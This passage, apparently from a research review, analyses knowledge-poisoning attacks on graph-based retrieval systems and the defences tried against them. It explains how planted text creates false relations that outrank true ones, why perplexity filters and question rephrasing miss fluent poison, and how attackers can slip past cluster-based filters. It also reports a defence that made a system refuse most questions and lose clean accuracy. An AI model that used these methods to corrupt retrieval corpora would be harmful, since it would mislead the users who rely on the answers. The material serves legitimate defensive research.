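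The formula is reasonable for random errors, such as extraction mistakes, but it doesn't describe an attacker, who chooses which links to falsify. An attacker who targets question A needs only one false link. If that link displaces the true one with probability q, the attack succeeds with probability q whether the chain has two links or ten. The links also don't fail independently, since the attacker picks the ones that serve the most questions.

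The results for three-hop questions fit this second account. In tests by Liang and colleagues, GRAGPoison succeeded on 87.8% of 130 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, compared with 89.2% of their main, mostly two-hop set. If the attack falsified each link independently, 89.2% on two-hop questions would imply a 67% chance of falsifying each link, and the three-hop rate should have been 96.5%. That is well outside the measured rate's margin of error, which is about six points with 130 questions.

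The test can't rule out that length matters. Three-hop questions are usually harder even without an attack, and the test counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, so some of the 87.8% may be questions that GraphRAG would have got wrong anyway. The attack also used slightly more text, at 131.9 tokens per question instead of 122.3.

Zhao and colleagues provide a rougher comparison by inserting triples into pieces of Freebase. About 65% of the questions in WebQSP need one hop and the rest need two. In the harder set, CWQ, 41% need one hop, 39% need two and 21% need three or more. The table shows how often the system's first answer was correct and how often it was one of the attacker's.

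| System | Questions | First answer correct, no attack | First answer correct, under attack | First answer is the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | WebQSP | 79.6% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| RoG | CWQ | 56.9% | 40.0% | 43.2% |
| GCR | WebQSP | 78.5% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| GCR | CWQ | 53.0% | 47.4% | 19.1% |
| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 76.7% | 66.2% | 18.9% |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 53.9% | 46.3% | 29.0% |

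All three systems lost fewer correct answers on CWQ than on WebQSP, but the attacker's answers ranked first at least as often on CWQ. This is possible because an attacker's answer can replace one that was already wrong. For RoG on CWQ, the share of correct first answers fell by 17 points, while the attacker's answers ranked first on 43% of questions. Unless the attack also corrected some wrong answers, about 26% of questions went from one wrong answer to another, compared with about 12% on WebQSP.

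Zhao and colleagues give a similar reason for the smaller losses on CWQ: systems that already do badly on a question set have fewer correct answers to lose. Whether longer questions look more vulnerable therefore depends on the measure. The attack caused more newly wrong answers on the set with shorter questions, but it was at least as successful at getting systems to give the attacker's answers on the set with longer ones.

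The two sets also differ in more than the number of hops. About 71% of CWQ questions have a single correct answer, compared with 51% in WebQSP. Results by number of hops within each set would be better evidence, but the paper does not give them.

### Local and global search

The way a system searches its graph seems to matter more than the number of hops. Chen and colleagues measured the success of each attack under local and global search. In GraphRAG, the average success rate under global search was 20% to 45% of the rate under local search. In LightRAG, it was 73% to 82% of the local rate.

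LightRAG's global search doesn't use summaries, so it can pass on an individual false relation directly. This fits the explanation that summaries dampen small injections, because a small amount of planted text can't change the summary of a large community much.

GRAGPoison is a test of this explanation because its supporting relations should pull the bridge into a community made up mostly of false entities, and the community's summary should reflect them. Yet it succeeded on an average of 10.7% of questions in GraphRAG's global search, the same as PoisonedRAG, which adds no such relations. Either the false communities did not form, or their summaries ranked too low for nano-GraphRAG to use. In the second case, the full version of GraphRAG might give a different result.

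Global search might also have an advantage here because the questions are poorly suited to it. Two of the three question sets come from a benchmark that includes questions that require combining scattered information, which is what community summaries are for, but Chen and colleagues do not report results for those questions separately. A success rate for individual target questions would also miss the harm that a false claim in a summary could do to answers to broad questions.

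### Larger collections

A fixed amount of poison might become less effective as the collection grows. To test this, Liang and colleagues built four graphs from scratch, each using a different share of the MuSiQue documents, and attacked each with GRAGPoison.

| Share of the documents | Success rate | Planted tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92.5% | 143.2 |
| 50% | 91.4% | 134.7 |
| 75% | 89.6% | 134.5 |
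| 100% | 89.2% | 122.3 |

Attack success fell by 3.3 percentage points as the collection grew fourfold, or about 1.7 points per doubling. At that pace, the attack would still succeed about 73% of the time in a collection a thousand times larger, though the data don't show that the pace would hold. Even the largest collection tested was small, since the full graph had only 1,876 entities and 823 relations.

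The token counts suggest that something besides the size of the collection changed. The attacker in this setting writes the poison from the questions alone, so the same questions should always produce about the same amount of text. Liang and colleagues suggest that larger graphs offer more shared relations, but an attacker who can't see the graph could benefit from these only if the target questions changed too. If they did, the table mixes the effect of size with the effect of easier questions.

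The kind of document added probably matters more than the number. Local search starts from the entities closest to the question, so a thousand new pages about canals in another country would hardly affect how relations about Ivo Brell and Ana Reyl rank. Forty new pages about Reyl's other buildings would give her forty more links and could push the false relation down the ranking. A test of dilution would need to add documents about the entities under attack.

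Adding more poison also has limited value, as tests of GRAGPoison's supporting relations showed. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that their results changed little beyond four triples per false answer.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

The largest test of planted text in a graph, *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), predates most of this research. It studied graphs that software builds from medical papers to suggest which drugs might treat a disease. The graph came from 3,818,528 papers and contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Embedding models ranked the drugs by their relevance to each disease.

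The first attack added one false link between a drug and a disease, without any text. This raised the share of drugs that ranked first for the target disease from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%.

The researchers then tested whether text could create a drug–disease link. They took real abstracts, swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that had no link in the graph, and ran four programs that extract relations. At least 30% of the pairs became linked. They also had ChatGPT write an abstract about a chosen drug and disease, which a smaller biomedical model then rewrote. Adding one such abstract per pair moved 71.3% of pairs from the top 1,000 into the top ten. The gain was smaller when they used a strict filter to remove suspicious links.

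A single false abstract had this much effect in a collection of millions because the rest of the collection had little or nothing linking the drug to the disease. Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and that larger graphs with more types of entity were harder to poison, although the attack still worked well under a loose filter on a graph of 120,000 nodes. Promoting one drug for every disease was much harder, and a single abstract was clearly less effective than a link added directly. Adding more links helped the attack, up to about ten, and the best diseases to attach them to were often the same few well-connected ones.

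A tiny change to the text strongly changed what the system recommended, so in that sense the injection was amplified. The graph itself hardly changed, because one abstract adds very few links. Wen and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which most of the relations changed, though some of that was probably ordinary variation between runs.

The medical result is not direct evidence about question answering. The embedding models learn from the false link as if it were true, so their training is meant to rank that pair higher. The study had no language model to weigh the false claim against other evidence, and it made no comparison with ordinary text search. It also ranked a direct link between two entities, so there was no chain for a false link to break.

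No test of question answering on text-built graphs comes close to this scale. The largest graph that Liang and colleagues describe has 2,744 entities, and the index used by He had 850 text chunks. Most of the models are also old. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in the main GRAGPoison tests and in those by Park and colleagues, and the newest models that Chen and colleagues tried date from 2025. The tests by He date from October and November 2026, but they used a single answering model, and He warns that the results may not apply to open collections. Stronger models could change the results in either direction, because a better extracting model would miss fewer planted relations, while a better answering model might detect more conflicts between those relations and the genuine text.

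## Why checks on wording and rephrased questions miss the poison

Most of the defences tried on graph-based systems come from flat retrieval. They look for text that reads strangely, reword the question, or have the model check the evidence against what it already knows. On graphs they have stopped very few attacks. Nearly all of these tests appear in papers that propose the attacks, so the researchers had little reason to tune a defence until it worked. The results show that off-the-shelf versions fail, but they don't show that the ideas can't work.

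### Poison that reads like ordinary text

A perplexity filter flags any passage whose perplexity, as measured by a language model, exceeds a threshold. This can catch attacks that search for token strings that fool a retriever, because those strings tend to look like gibberish. But if the poison is a fluent sentence saying that Ivo Brell designed the Varlo Bridge, it reads no more oddly than a sentence naming Ana Reyl.

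Liang and colleagues tried such a filter on GRAGPoison's text. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random poisoned passage as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.53 when GPT-4o wrote the poison and 0.68 when the smaller Llama model did. Guessing would give 0.5. For the Llama text, a threshold that caught 80% of the poison also flagged 60% of the clean text.

Those rates are worse than they sound, because most passages in a real collection are clean. If the Varlo archive held 10,000 passages and an attacker had planted 100 of them, the filter would catch 80 planted passages and flag 5,940 clean ones. Only 1.3% of the flagged passages would be poisoned, barely more than the 1% expected in a random sample. For half of the flagged passages to be poisoned, the filter could flag only 0.8% of the clean passages.

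Deleting everything flagged would be no better. Question A needs both the page that names Reyl as the designer and the biography that mentions Porto. If the filter independently removes each clean page with 60% probability, both survive only 16% of the time.

The graph makes filtering harder because it limits when a filter can work. In flat retrieval, a filter can check the ten passages after the system fetches them. If five of those are planted, 57% of the passages the same poor filter flags would be planted. In a system that builds a graph, the extracting model has by then turned the planted text into entity and relation descriptions and merged them with genuine ones, so screening the retrieved passages leaves those descriptions in the prompt. He saw this happen with a genuine amendment. His filter withheld the amendment's text chunks, but its wording still reached the model through the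 graph's descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases he could measure. To keep a false relation out of the graph, a defender has to screen the whole collection before indexing, where poison is rarest and false alarms do the most harm.

Perplexity filters also fail on flat retrieval, so the graph is not the main reason they miss the poison. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested one on PoisonedRAG's original poisoned passages for Natural Questions. At its normal threshold, the filter missed all of them. When they loosened the threshold until the filter flagged 5% of clean passages, it still missed 81% of the poisoned ones.

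### Filters that look for the question

Some filters have done much better on flat retrieval. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), checks for a jump in perplexity between the two halves of a passage and for unusual similarity to the question. Kumar and Sahaym's version missed 19% of PoisonedRAG's passages.

RAGuard seems to depend heavily on the question that PoisonedRAG copies into each passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the copied question, the retriever still found 93% of the passages, but RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. They surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used poison containing the question.

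Attacks designed for graphs don't need to copy the question. GRAGPoison states a false relation in the wording of the true one, and KEPo writes a forged history with dates. A filter that mostly detects copied questions would therefore detect little in either. Both filters and attacks can change, though, and a filter trained on forged histories might do better on them. Kumar and Sahaym's tests are also small, with 40 questions per condition.

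### Asking a model to spot the poison

A language model can check each passage for signs of poisoning, but a false statement about where an engineer studied usually contains none. The universal attack by Wen and colleagues is even harder to spot, because its edits barely change each sentence's meaning for a human reader.

Wen and colleagues tested a language-model detector given a few examples, a perplexity filter based on GPT-2 (a small 2019 model), and a check on similarity of meaning. Precision is the share of flagged chunks that were poisoned, recall is the share of poisoned chunks that the detector flagged, and F1 combines the two.

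| Attack | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Perplexity filter | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Targeted | Language model | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Universal | Similarity check | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Universal | Perplexity filter | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Universal | Language model | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

These scores are low enough to raise questions about the test. The targeted attack rewrites about three chunks, and *The Little Prince* would fill around 20 chunks at GraphRAG's usual size. A detector that flagged every chunk would then have a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.26, twice the best score in the table. The scores may be low because GPT-4o's rewrites read more smoothly than the human originals, so a filter for surprising text would tend to flag the clean chunks.

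The scores for the universal attack are harder to explain. The method replaces every chunk with an edited version, so any chunk a detector flagged should have been a correct catch. A precision of 0.05 means most chunks in the test were clean, which does not fit the method as described.

The similarity check is a strange defence to include, because it compares each edited chunk with the original. A defender who had kept a copy of a trusted document from before the attack could easily find every edit by comparing the two versions word by word.

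Chen and colleagues tried two defences against planted commands on KEPo. One scans retrieved text for suspicious patterns such as orders to the model, and the other adds an instruction that overrides any orders in the retrieved text. KEPo's histories contain no orders, so neither defence had much to act on. Together with rephrasing the question, these are the only defences they tested:

| Defence | Success on novels | Success on medical questions |
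|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| Rephrasing the question | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Instruction to ignore orders | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Scanning for suspicious text | 41.0% | 42.9% |

The defences lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.6 points, and at least 98.6% of the poisoned tokens remained after each one. The undefended rates match those Chen and colleagues report for GraphRAG's global search. The table doesn't cover local search, the mode most users with a specific question would choose, where KEPo succeeded on 70.3% and 63.2% of the same questions.

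Attackers who alter derived structures may leave no wording to check. Park and colleagues report that more than 99% of their changes evaded both a perplexity filter and a rephrasing defence. In one setting, they changed stored ranking scores, which are numbers, so a perplexity filter had no text to measure. The percentages look unreliable, though. The attack altered 49 scores in that setting, so catching even one would have lowered the evasion rate to about 98%. The paper reports 99.79%, so Park and colleagues must have counted something other than altered scores.

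### Rephrasing the question

Rephrasing is meant to stop poison that depends on the exact wording of the question. If an attacker has copied the question into a passage, a reworded question should match that passage less closely, and the system might retrieve a genuine passage instead.

Rephrasing the question was already a weak defence on flat retrieval. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* found that it had limited effect against PoisonedRAG on all three question sets it used. *Confundo* (2026), which proposes another attack on flat retrieval, reports that rephrasing the question lowered the attack's success rate from 88% to 81% when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers. Rephrasing the retrieved passages instead lowered it to 76%, and doing both lowered it to 73%.

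On GraphRAG, Liang and colleagues found that rephrasing questions lowered GRAGPoison's success by 0 to 2.9 points. Local search matches the question to entities, and a reworded question still has to mention the same ones. "Where did the Varlo Bridge's designer study?" and "At which school did the engineer behind the Varlo Bridge train?" both lead to the bridge's node, which has the false relation to Brell. Wen and colleagues also argue that any rewording will lead to the entities their attacks corrupted, but they did not test this. For global search, the wording should matter even less, because the software reads summaries that a model wrote before anyone asked the question.

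Rephrasing the retrieved text is the more effective half of the defence in *Confundo*, but building a graph from text already does something similar by turning passages into descriptions. This removes odd wording and copied questions but not a clearly stated false relation, because extraction is designed to record relations.

### What the model already knows

A system can also tell the model to weigh the evidence against its own knowledge. Liang and colleagues found that this lowered GRAGPoison's success by 0.9 to 5.8 points, more than rephrasing did but still not much.

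Their tests should have favoured this defence, because the documents drew on public sources and the model probably knew many of the true relations. It would know nothing about a private archive. A two-hop question is also harder to check from memory than a simple one, because the model has to recall who designed the bridge before it can notice that the evidence names someone else. Even a model that remembers Reyl may accept Brell, since according to the planted text the record changed after the model's training data ended.

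People use retrieval largely because the model's knowledge is incomplete or out of date, so a system that favored that knowledge over the documents would also reject genuine corrections.

### Comparing repeated answers

Another defence asks the same question several times and compares the reasoning. It assumes that a model given both true and false evidence will sometimes follow one and sometimes the other, so disagreement is a warning sign.

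Liang and colleagues found that this stopped about 10% of attacks on two of their question sets and none on the cyber-security questions. The attack undermines the assumption because the supporting relations can push the true relation out of the prompt, and the planted story explains away any true evidence that remains. The model then has one coherent path, which it follows consistently.

The cyber-security result suggests that the model took the false path very consistently. If it did so 90% of the time, five independent attempts would all agree on that path only 59% of the time, and the check would often raise an alarm. At 99%, they would all agree 95% of the time. A strict check that required all five attempts to agree would therefore miss every attack only if the model almost always took the false path. A looser check would tolerate more disagreement, but it would also catch fewer attacks.

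A person reading the answers would not do much better than these checks at spotting the poisoning. In He's tests on building guidance, poisoning lowered the system's accuracy by 21.6 points on the questions it answered, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points. The model's ratings of its own confidence also became a much worse guide to whether it was right.

### What a defender would test

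These results don't show how well a serious defender could do. The attack papers mostly ran standard defences once against a finished attack, and some of those defences, like the instruction to ignore orders, were designed for a different kind of poison. A serious defender would start from the forged histories and false relations, and would probably give the detector more than one passage at a time, including the source of each claim or the steps between the question and the answer.

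Of the 21 defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 give no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use. A good AUC does not make up for this, because it doesn't show how a detector performs at a particular threshold. When they padded planted medical passages to normal length with shuffled words, their detector kept an AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poison at its set threshold. Adjusting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms reduced the miss rate to 32.1%.

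Tests of a detector should also let the attacker adapt to it. Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker reword each document, using up to 500 queries to check whether their detector would admit it, and 97.7% of the poisoned documents then got through. They make no claim about defence based on this detector, which seems right given that result.

He's thesis is the closest to a fair test on a graph-based system, although it covers different defences from those here. He registered his criteria before running any attack. The attack success rate with the defence had to be at most half the rate without it and no higher than 10%, and the test had to rule out a loss of five points or more in accuracy on the clean index. His full defence met the first criterion. But every version that checked the answer against its cited evidence met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean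 questions fell by up to 74 points. In the main experiment, that check never reported a contradiction. It triggered refusals because it could not confirm the answers.

A test of this kind for text-built graphs would also need to examine the graph. Chen and colleagues counted the poisoned tokens that survived each defence, but a single surviving sentence can create a false relation, and deleting a clean page can remove a true one. Counting the false relations that still enter the graph and the true relations lost to the filter would show the defence's effect on the graph before any question is asked.

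## Defences that use sources, reasoning steps and graph structure

An attacker can make a false relation read as convincingly as a true one, so some newer defences ignore the wording. They judge a relation by which document it came from, how well it fits the other steps of the answer, how much other evidence supports it, or who added the links that raised its rank. Researchers have tested some of these on graph-based systems and others only on flat retrieval, and a few are untested proposals.

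### Trust scores for sources

Liang and colleagues propose giving each source a trust score that the system keeps while it builds and uses the graph. During indexing, the model would record how far to trust the source behind each entity, relation and summary. Local search would rank evidence by trust as well as by degree and similarity. The prompt would tell the answering model to prefer trusted evidence and to express uncertainty when equally trusted sources disagree.

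They tested a simpler version because the full one would require re-engineering GraphRAG. To each text in the collection, they added a sentence with a trustworthiness rating, which was 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

The researchers knew which texts were poisoned when they set the ratings, but a defender would not. A real rating scheme would sometimes give a 5 to a false page that an attacker got onto a respected site, and a 3 to an honest page on an obscure one. The test had no honest texts with low ratings, so it doesn't show how many correct answers GraphRAG would lose by using ratings. Even with perfect ratings, the attack worked on nearly half the questions. Some of those may be questions that GraphRAG gets wrong without an attack, and an answer that only said the sources disagreed would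 probably also have counted as a success for the attacker.

It is also unclear how the ratings worked. GraphRAG's ranking code does not read them, so they must have influenced the language models. The extracting model may have copied them into the descriptions, or the answering model may have read them in the original text chunks.

The system has to record each document's source when the document arrives, because the attacker controls what the text says about its origin. Chen and colleagues plant forged histories that cite invented reports from authoritative-sounding bodies, so a model that rated passages by the sources they mention would rate these histories highly.

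### A source filter on a text-built graph

He ran the most complete test of source filtering on a graph built from text. His filter uses a list of approved documents, each with a cryptographic hash, a value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A passage from a listed document with a matching hash gets a trust value of 2. Any passage the system can't trace to the list gets −1, which pushes it below the cut-off for inclusion in the prompt.

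He attacked 72 questions with false relations and ran each question three times. He also tried two other defences, alone and in combination. One removes relations that contradict a table of 145 known values from the building guidance, and the other checks each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cites. The results table counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

| Defence | Attack success | Correct on attacked questions | Correct on other questions |
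|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Table of known values | 16.7% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Source filter and table | 1.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

The source filter doubled the number of correct answers to attacked questions, and the system refused none of them. The table of known values made no measurable difference. It covered only about half of the questions, and most of the planted text stated that a rule applied in a different situation, which can't be checked against a table of numbers.

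The filter did not check whether anything was true. It did no harm on ordinary questions because every genuine document was on the list, so they all got the same trust value and kept their order. A second part of the filter penalises passages found by only one search method. When He changed the graph search this part used for comparison, accuracy on an unpoisoned index fell by 32 points.

Five of the 216 attacked answers still gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted passage. For two such questions from a later run, He captured the full prompt three times each. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the entity or relation descriptions and never in the passages. The filter acts on passages, but descriptions merged from several documents have no record of their sources.

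A genuine 2026 amendment got past the filter in the same way. He indexed it and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 with it indexed but not on the approved list, and 16 with it on the list. The filter looks harmless here only because it let the amendment's descriptions through. If it had blocked them too, the score would presumably have stayed near 3.

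He therefore recommends checking documents before indexing, with a signed list and a log of who admitted what. He did not test this, but it should stop planted documents completely unless someone approves one by mistake. It should also catch edits made after approval, since the document's hash would no longer match. It would not catch Wen and colleagues' small edits if they were already in the Wikipedia page when the system first copied it.

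### Trust in merged descriptions

If descriptions are to have their own trust scores, the system needs a rule for combining sources. *MAP-Graph* (2026) gives one for a different setting, a memory that several AI agents share and that records each item's sources. An item's source trust is the lowest trust score among its sources. *MAP-Graph* multiplies this by 0.25 if any source is marked as untrusted or poisoned, and by 0.15 if any has been revoked. Each highly trusted source raises the result by 5%, up to a total of 20%.

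Suppose GraphRAG used this rule in the Varlo archive, where the bridge page and the biography each score 1. An attacker plants a page that mentions Ana Reyl and scores 0.6. GraphRAG merges the three mentions into one description of Reyl and lowers its source trust to 0.6, so the attacker has made the true description less trusted just by mentioning her. If GraphRAG used the average instead, the description would score 0.87, and any false statement in it would be trusted more because of the true ones.

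Neither rule works well because one score has to cover a text that mixes true and false sentences. The system could keep each claim separate, with its own source, but would then lose some of the benefit of merging.

In *MAP-Graph*, an item with no recorded sources gets a source trust of 0.80, more than an item traced to a source that scores 0.6. An attacker with access to the stored data could raise a false description's score by deleting the record of where it came from.

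### Source trust on the Varlo Bridge

Trust scores could offset the supporting relations that GRAGPoison uses to raise a false relation's rank. Suppose local search multiplied each relation's combined degree by its source's trust score, which is 1 for the archive's pages and 0.6 for the attacker's website. With k supporting entities, the false relation to Ivo Brell would score 0.6 × (5 + 2k), and the relation to Reyl would score 7 + k.

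The attacker therefore needs more than 20 supporting entities, instead of three, for the false relation to rank higher. If the website scored 0.5 or less, no number would be enough, because each supporting entity would add no more to the false relation than to the true one. The system would also have to use trust when it selects entities, or the supporting entities could still crowd out Reyl.

This defence fails when someone edits a trusted page. If someone changes Porto to Ghent in the biography, the false relation gets the full score of 1, and no other page contradicts it.

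The scoring can also suppress a genuine correction. Suppose a researcher finds the original drawings, which show that Brell designed the bridge, and publishes them on a personal website that scores 0.6. The relation to Brell scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, the one to Reyl still scores 7, and the system keeps naming Reyl. An attacker's page would get the same score as the researcher's. If the archive published the correction itself, the scores would be 5 and 7, and the answering model would probably receive both claims with equal trust. It could then report the disagreement or follow the more recent page.

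Trust scores make the system repeat what established sources say. This works better for building guidance, where the regulator's answer is correct by definition, than for history or news, where the first person to get something right may not be well known.

### Checking each step of the reasoning

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues presented the defence HoG-GRAG at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to He, the system splits a multi-hop question into ordered sub-questions, monitors each hop for inconsistencies that poisoning causes, and prunes the compromised entities and relations.

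For question A, the sub-questions would be who designed the Varlo Bridge and where that person studied. Splitting the question should help against GRAGPoison, because searching for the designer alone leaves more room in the prompt for the true relation, which the supporting relations might otherwise push out. The system would then find both Reyl and Brell and detect the conflict.

It still has to decide which of the two to remove. One clue is whether the next step in the path can be found. The archive records where Reyl studied but not where Brell did, so the path through Brell cannot be completed. This would expose an attacker who wanted any wrong answer and planted only a false designer. An attacker who wanted a particular answer would also plant a link from Brell to Ghent, making both paths complete.

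Suppose instead that the archive has published the genuine correction. The path through Brell is still incomplete, because nobody has written his biography. A system that preferred complete paths would remove Brell and answer Porto, when the right response is that the archive doesn't record where the designer studied. The more recently a fact has changed, the less the rest of the graph will contain about it, so this kind of check would tend to reject corrections.

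A check at each hop also finds no conflict if only one answer remains. After someone changes Porto to Ghent in the biography, the first sub-question gives Reyl and the second gives Ghent, with no contradiction. Several answers to one sub-question are often normal, so the system has to know which relations can have only one value. For example, Question B is about what else the designer built, and two buildings by the same engineer are not evidence of poisoning.

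Removing one relation does less damage than refusing the whole question, which He's answer check usually did. But wrongly removed relations add up over the hops, as false ones do. Each sub-question also needs its own search and probably at least one more call to the language model, so the amount of computation grows with the number of hops.

*ReliableRAG* (2026) rates individual triples at each hop for relevance and for credibility (on a scale from 0 to 10) instead of looking for conflicts. It then builds the chain of reasoning from the most reliable triples. This should work well against triples that make no sense, such as those in Zhao and colleagues' attack on curated graphs that say a river designed a bridge, which a conflict check might miss. The scoring should do little against the claim about Brell, since one engineer is as plausible as another. GCR's second model, which chooses among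 the proposed answers, probably has the same limit.

### Agreement among passages

Some defences for flat retrieval compare the retrieved passages with one another. Zheng, Gema and colleagues observe in *GRADA* that planted passages resemble the question but have little in common with the genuine passages retrieved with them. Their method therefore ranks a passage higher if other retrieved passages resemble it.

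*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats strong similarity among retrieved passages as a warning sign of poisoning. Attackers often plant several passages with the same false claim, and these resemble one another more than genuine passages do. In 862 of 900 test cases, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved planted passages into one cluster.

The system first retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-copies. It then groups the rest by similarity, with a threshold that it sets separately for each question, and gives each cluster i a suspicion score:

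Sᵢ = rᵢ × log(nᵢ + 1) × 1 / (σᵢ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, nᵢ is the number of passages in the cluster, σᵢ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight cluster that closely matches the question scores highest. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring cluster but considers only clusters of three or more passages, to avoid discarding too much genuine text.

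Jiao and colleagues tested it with five planted passages per question and six answering models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-5. The table gives the average share of questions where the response contained the attacker's answer. The white-box attacker can see inside the retriever and optimises the passages against it.

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 4.0% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
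| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6.0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| PoisonCraft | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.7% |

GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of the planted passages and at most 10% of the genuine ones. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions in Zou and colleagues' original tests, which used a different model and no defence.

The filter has a minimum cluster size, so an attacker who gets only one or two passages into the retrieved ten will never trigger it. CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and KEPo's separate histories each need only one text per question.

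GuardRAG would probably not transfer well to a graph. Local search uses source passages, and GRAGPoison's eight or so texts for each false relation might form a cluster among them. But the attack spreads its texts over different chunks, and a chunk that is mostly about something else might not join the cluster. Filtering relations would be harder, because GraphRAG merges repeated claims about the same two entities, so three versions of the claim about Brell become a single relation instead of a cluster. The supporting relations would still look like a cluster, but so would the genuine relations around a well-documented engineer. GraphRAG groups closely linked entities, so a filter that removed the tightest group near the question would often remove the correct answer.

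### Agreement among sources

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) builds a graph of the retrieved documents, not a knowledge graph, and links any two that contradict each other. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them, giving priority to the more reliable ones. For web search, a document's position in the results can serve as the measure of reliability, because search engines have long been designed to resist manipulation. The method has provable guarantees when the attacker controls a limited number of documents. It is intended for systems like Google's AI Overviews.

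The same idea could apply to relations, with an edge between "designed by Reyl" and "designed by Brell", though this is untested. A forged update would be difficult to handle, because if the planted page says that the archive credited Reyl until someone found the drawings, a program that looks for contradictions may find none.

Counting sources is another form of corroboration, and GraphRAG already records which chunks each relation came from. In the Varlo archive, one page names Reyl as the designer. GRAGPoison's texts would name Brell eight times, and if the attacker posted them under eight accounts, a simple count would favour Brell by eight to one. The count is useful only if the system can identify which sources are independent. Requiring two sources would also hold back genuine corrections that appear in only one.

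### Removing one source at a time

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the earlier filter of the same name, tests how much each passage influences the answer. The system answers the question with all five retrieved passages, then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. A passage is suspicious if removing it changes the answer or makes the model more certain. The system discards the most suspicious passage and answers again.

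The check reduced the attack success rate to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, with 5% to 30% of the passages poisoned. With a retriever trained to rank poisoned passages lower, 7.2% of attacks still succeeded when 10% of the passages were poisoned. The poisoned passages were genuine ones that a language model had rewritten. Kumar and colleagues say they still need to test the PoisonedRAG attack. The check takes six model runs per question instead of one.

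On two-hop questions, this method could remove the wrong passage. For question A, leaving out Reyl's biography changes the answer from "Porto" to "I don't know". That is a large change, so the biography might get the highest suspicion score even when no poison is present.

Leaving out one item at a time could fail on a graph for a different reason. The claim about Brell may appear in his description, a relation, a community report and several chunks. Removing one leaves the others, so the answer stays the same and nothing looks suspicious. The system would have to remove everything from one source together, which requires the same records of origin that trust scores need. Nobody seems to have tested this.

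### Limiting whose links count

GRAGPoison's supporting relations are added links that raise the rank of other content. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies a related attack on memories that several people or AI agents can write to. The attacker adds no false records, only links that change which genuine records the system retrieves. A source check does not detect the attack, because every record the model reads comes from a trusted writer.

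In HippoRAG 2, adding six links changed the selection for up to half of the questions that the system answers through its graph. Graphiti can rank facts by how often people mention them, and repeating a few of another user's own facts made 70% of 66 previously correct answers wrong.

For systems based on Personalized PageRank, Fei and colleagues can predict which selections are at risk before any attack. Suppose the attacker links an entity s, where the search starts, to a record w. Ignoring the score that other records lose, the selection changes if

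π(w) + (1 − α) × π(s) × W / (W + str(s)) > m

Here π is the score before the attack, α is the chance that the random walker jumps back to the start at each step, W is the weight of the new link, str(s) is the total weight of the links that s already has, and m is the score of the last record selected. With several starting entities, the middle term is a sum over them.

For example, suppose the Varlo Bridge has a score of 0.2 and three links of weight 1, with α = 0.5. A new link of weight 1 to a page on canals would add 0.5 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.025 to that page's score, raising it from 0.010 to 0.035 and putting it above the last selected page, which has 0.030. If the bridge already had 40 links, the new one would add only 0.0024, and the canal page would not be selected. On a graph that had not yet been attacked, these predictions ranked the selections that changed above those that did not with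 an AUC of 0.99.

Their defence, the own-records rule, counts a writer's links only where they touch that writer's own records, so an attacker's link between the bridge and somebody else's page has no effect. They prove that the rule limits a writer's influence on the scores of other people's records in proportion to the scores of the writer's own records. In the Graphiti test, the rule preserved 65 of the 66 correct answers. On a conversation memory with two writers, it lost no relevant records, whereas blocking the other writer entirely reduced recall by 17.9 points.

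They also tested a more obvious defence, which marks suspicious links and discards any selected record within two hops of one. It kept the correct record for only 17% of the attacked questions, compared with 50% with no defence. The attacker's links end at the victim's records, so the filter discards those too. In the Varlo archive, a filter that discarded everything near the false link from the bridge to Brell would discard the page that names Reyl.

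The own-records rule does not stop false records. A planted page that names Brell belongs to the attacker, so its links still count and the system can still retrieve it. For the same reason, the system can also retrieve a genuine correction. The rule needs a reliable record of who wrote what, and an attacker with several accounts would count as several writers.

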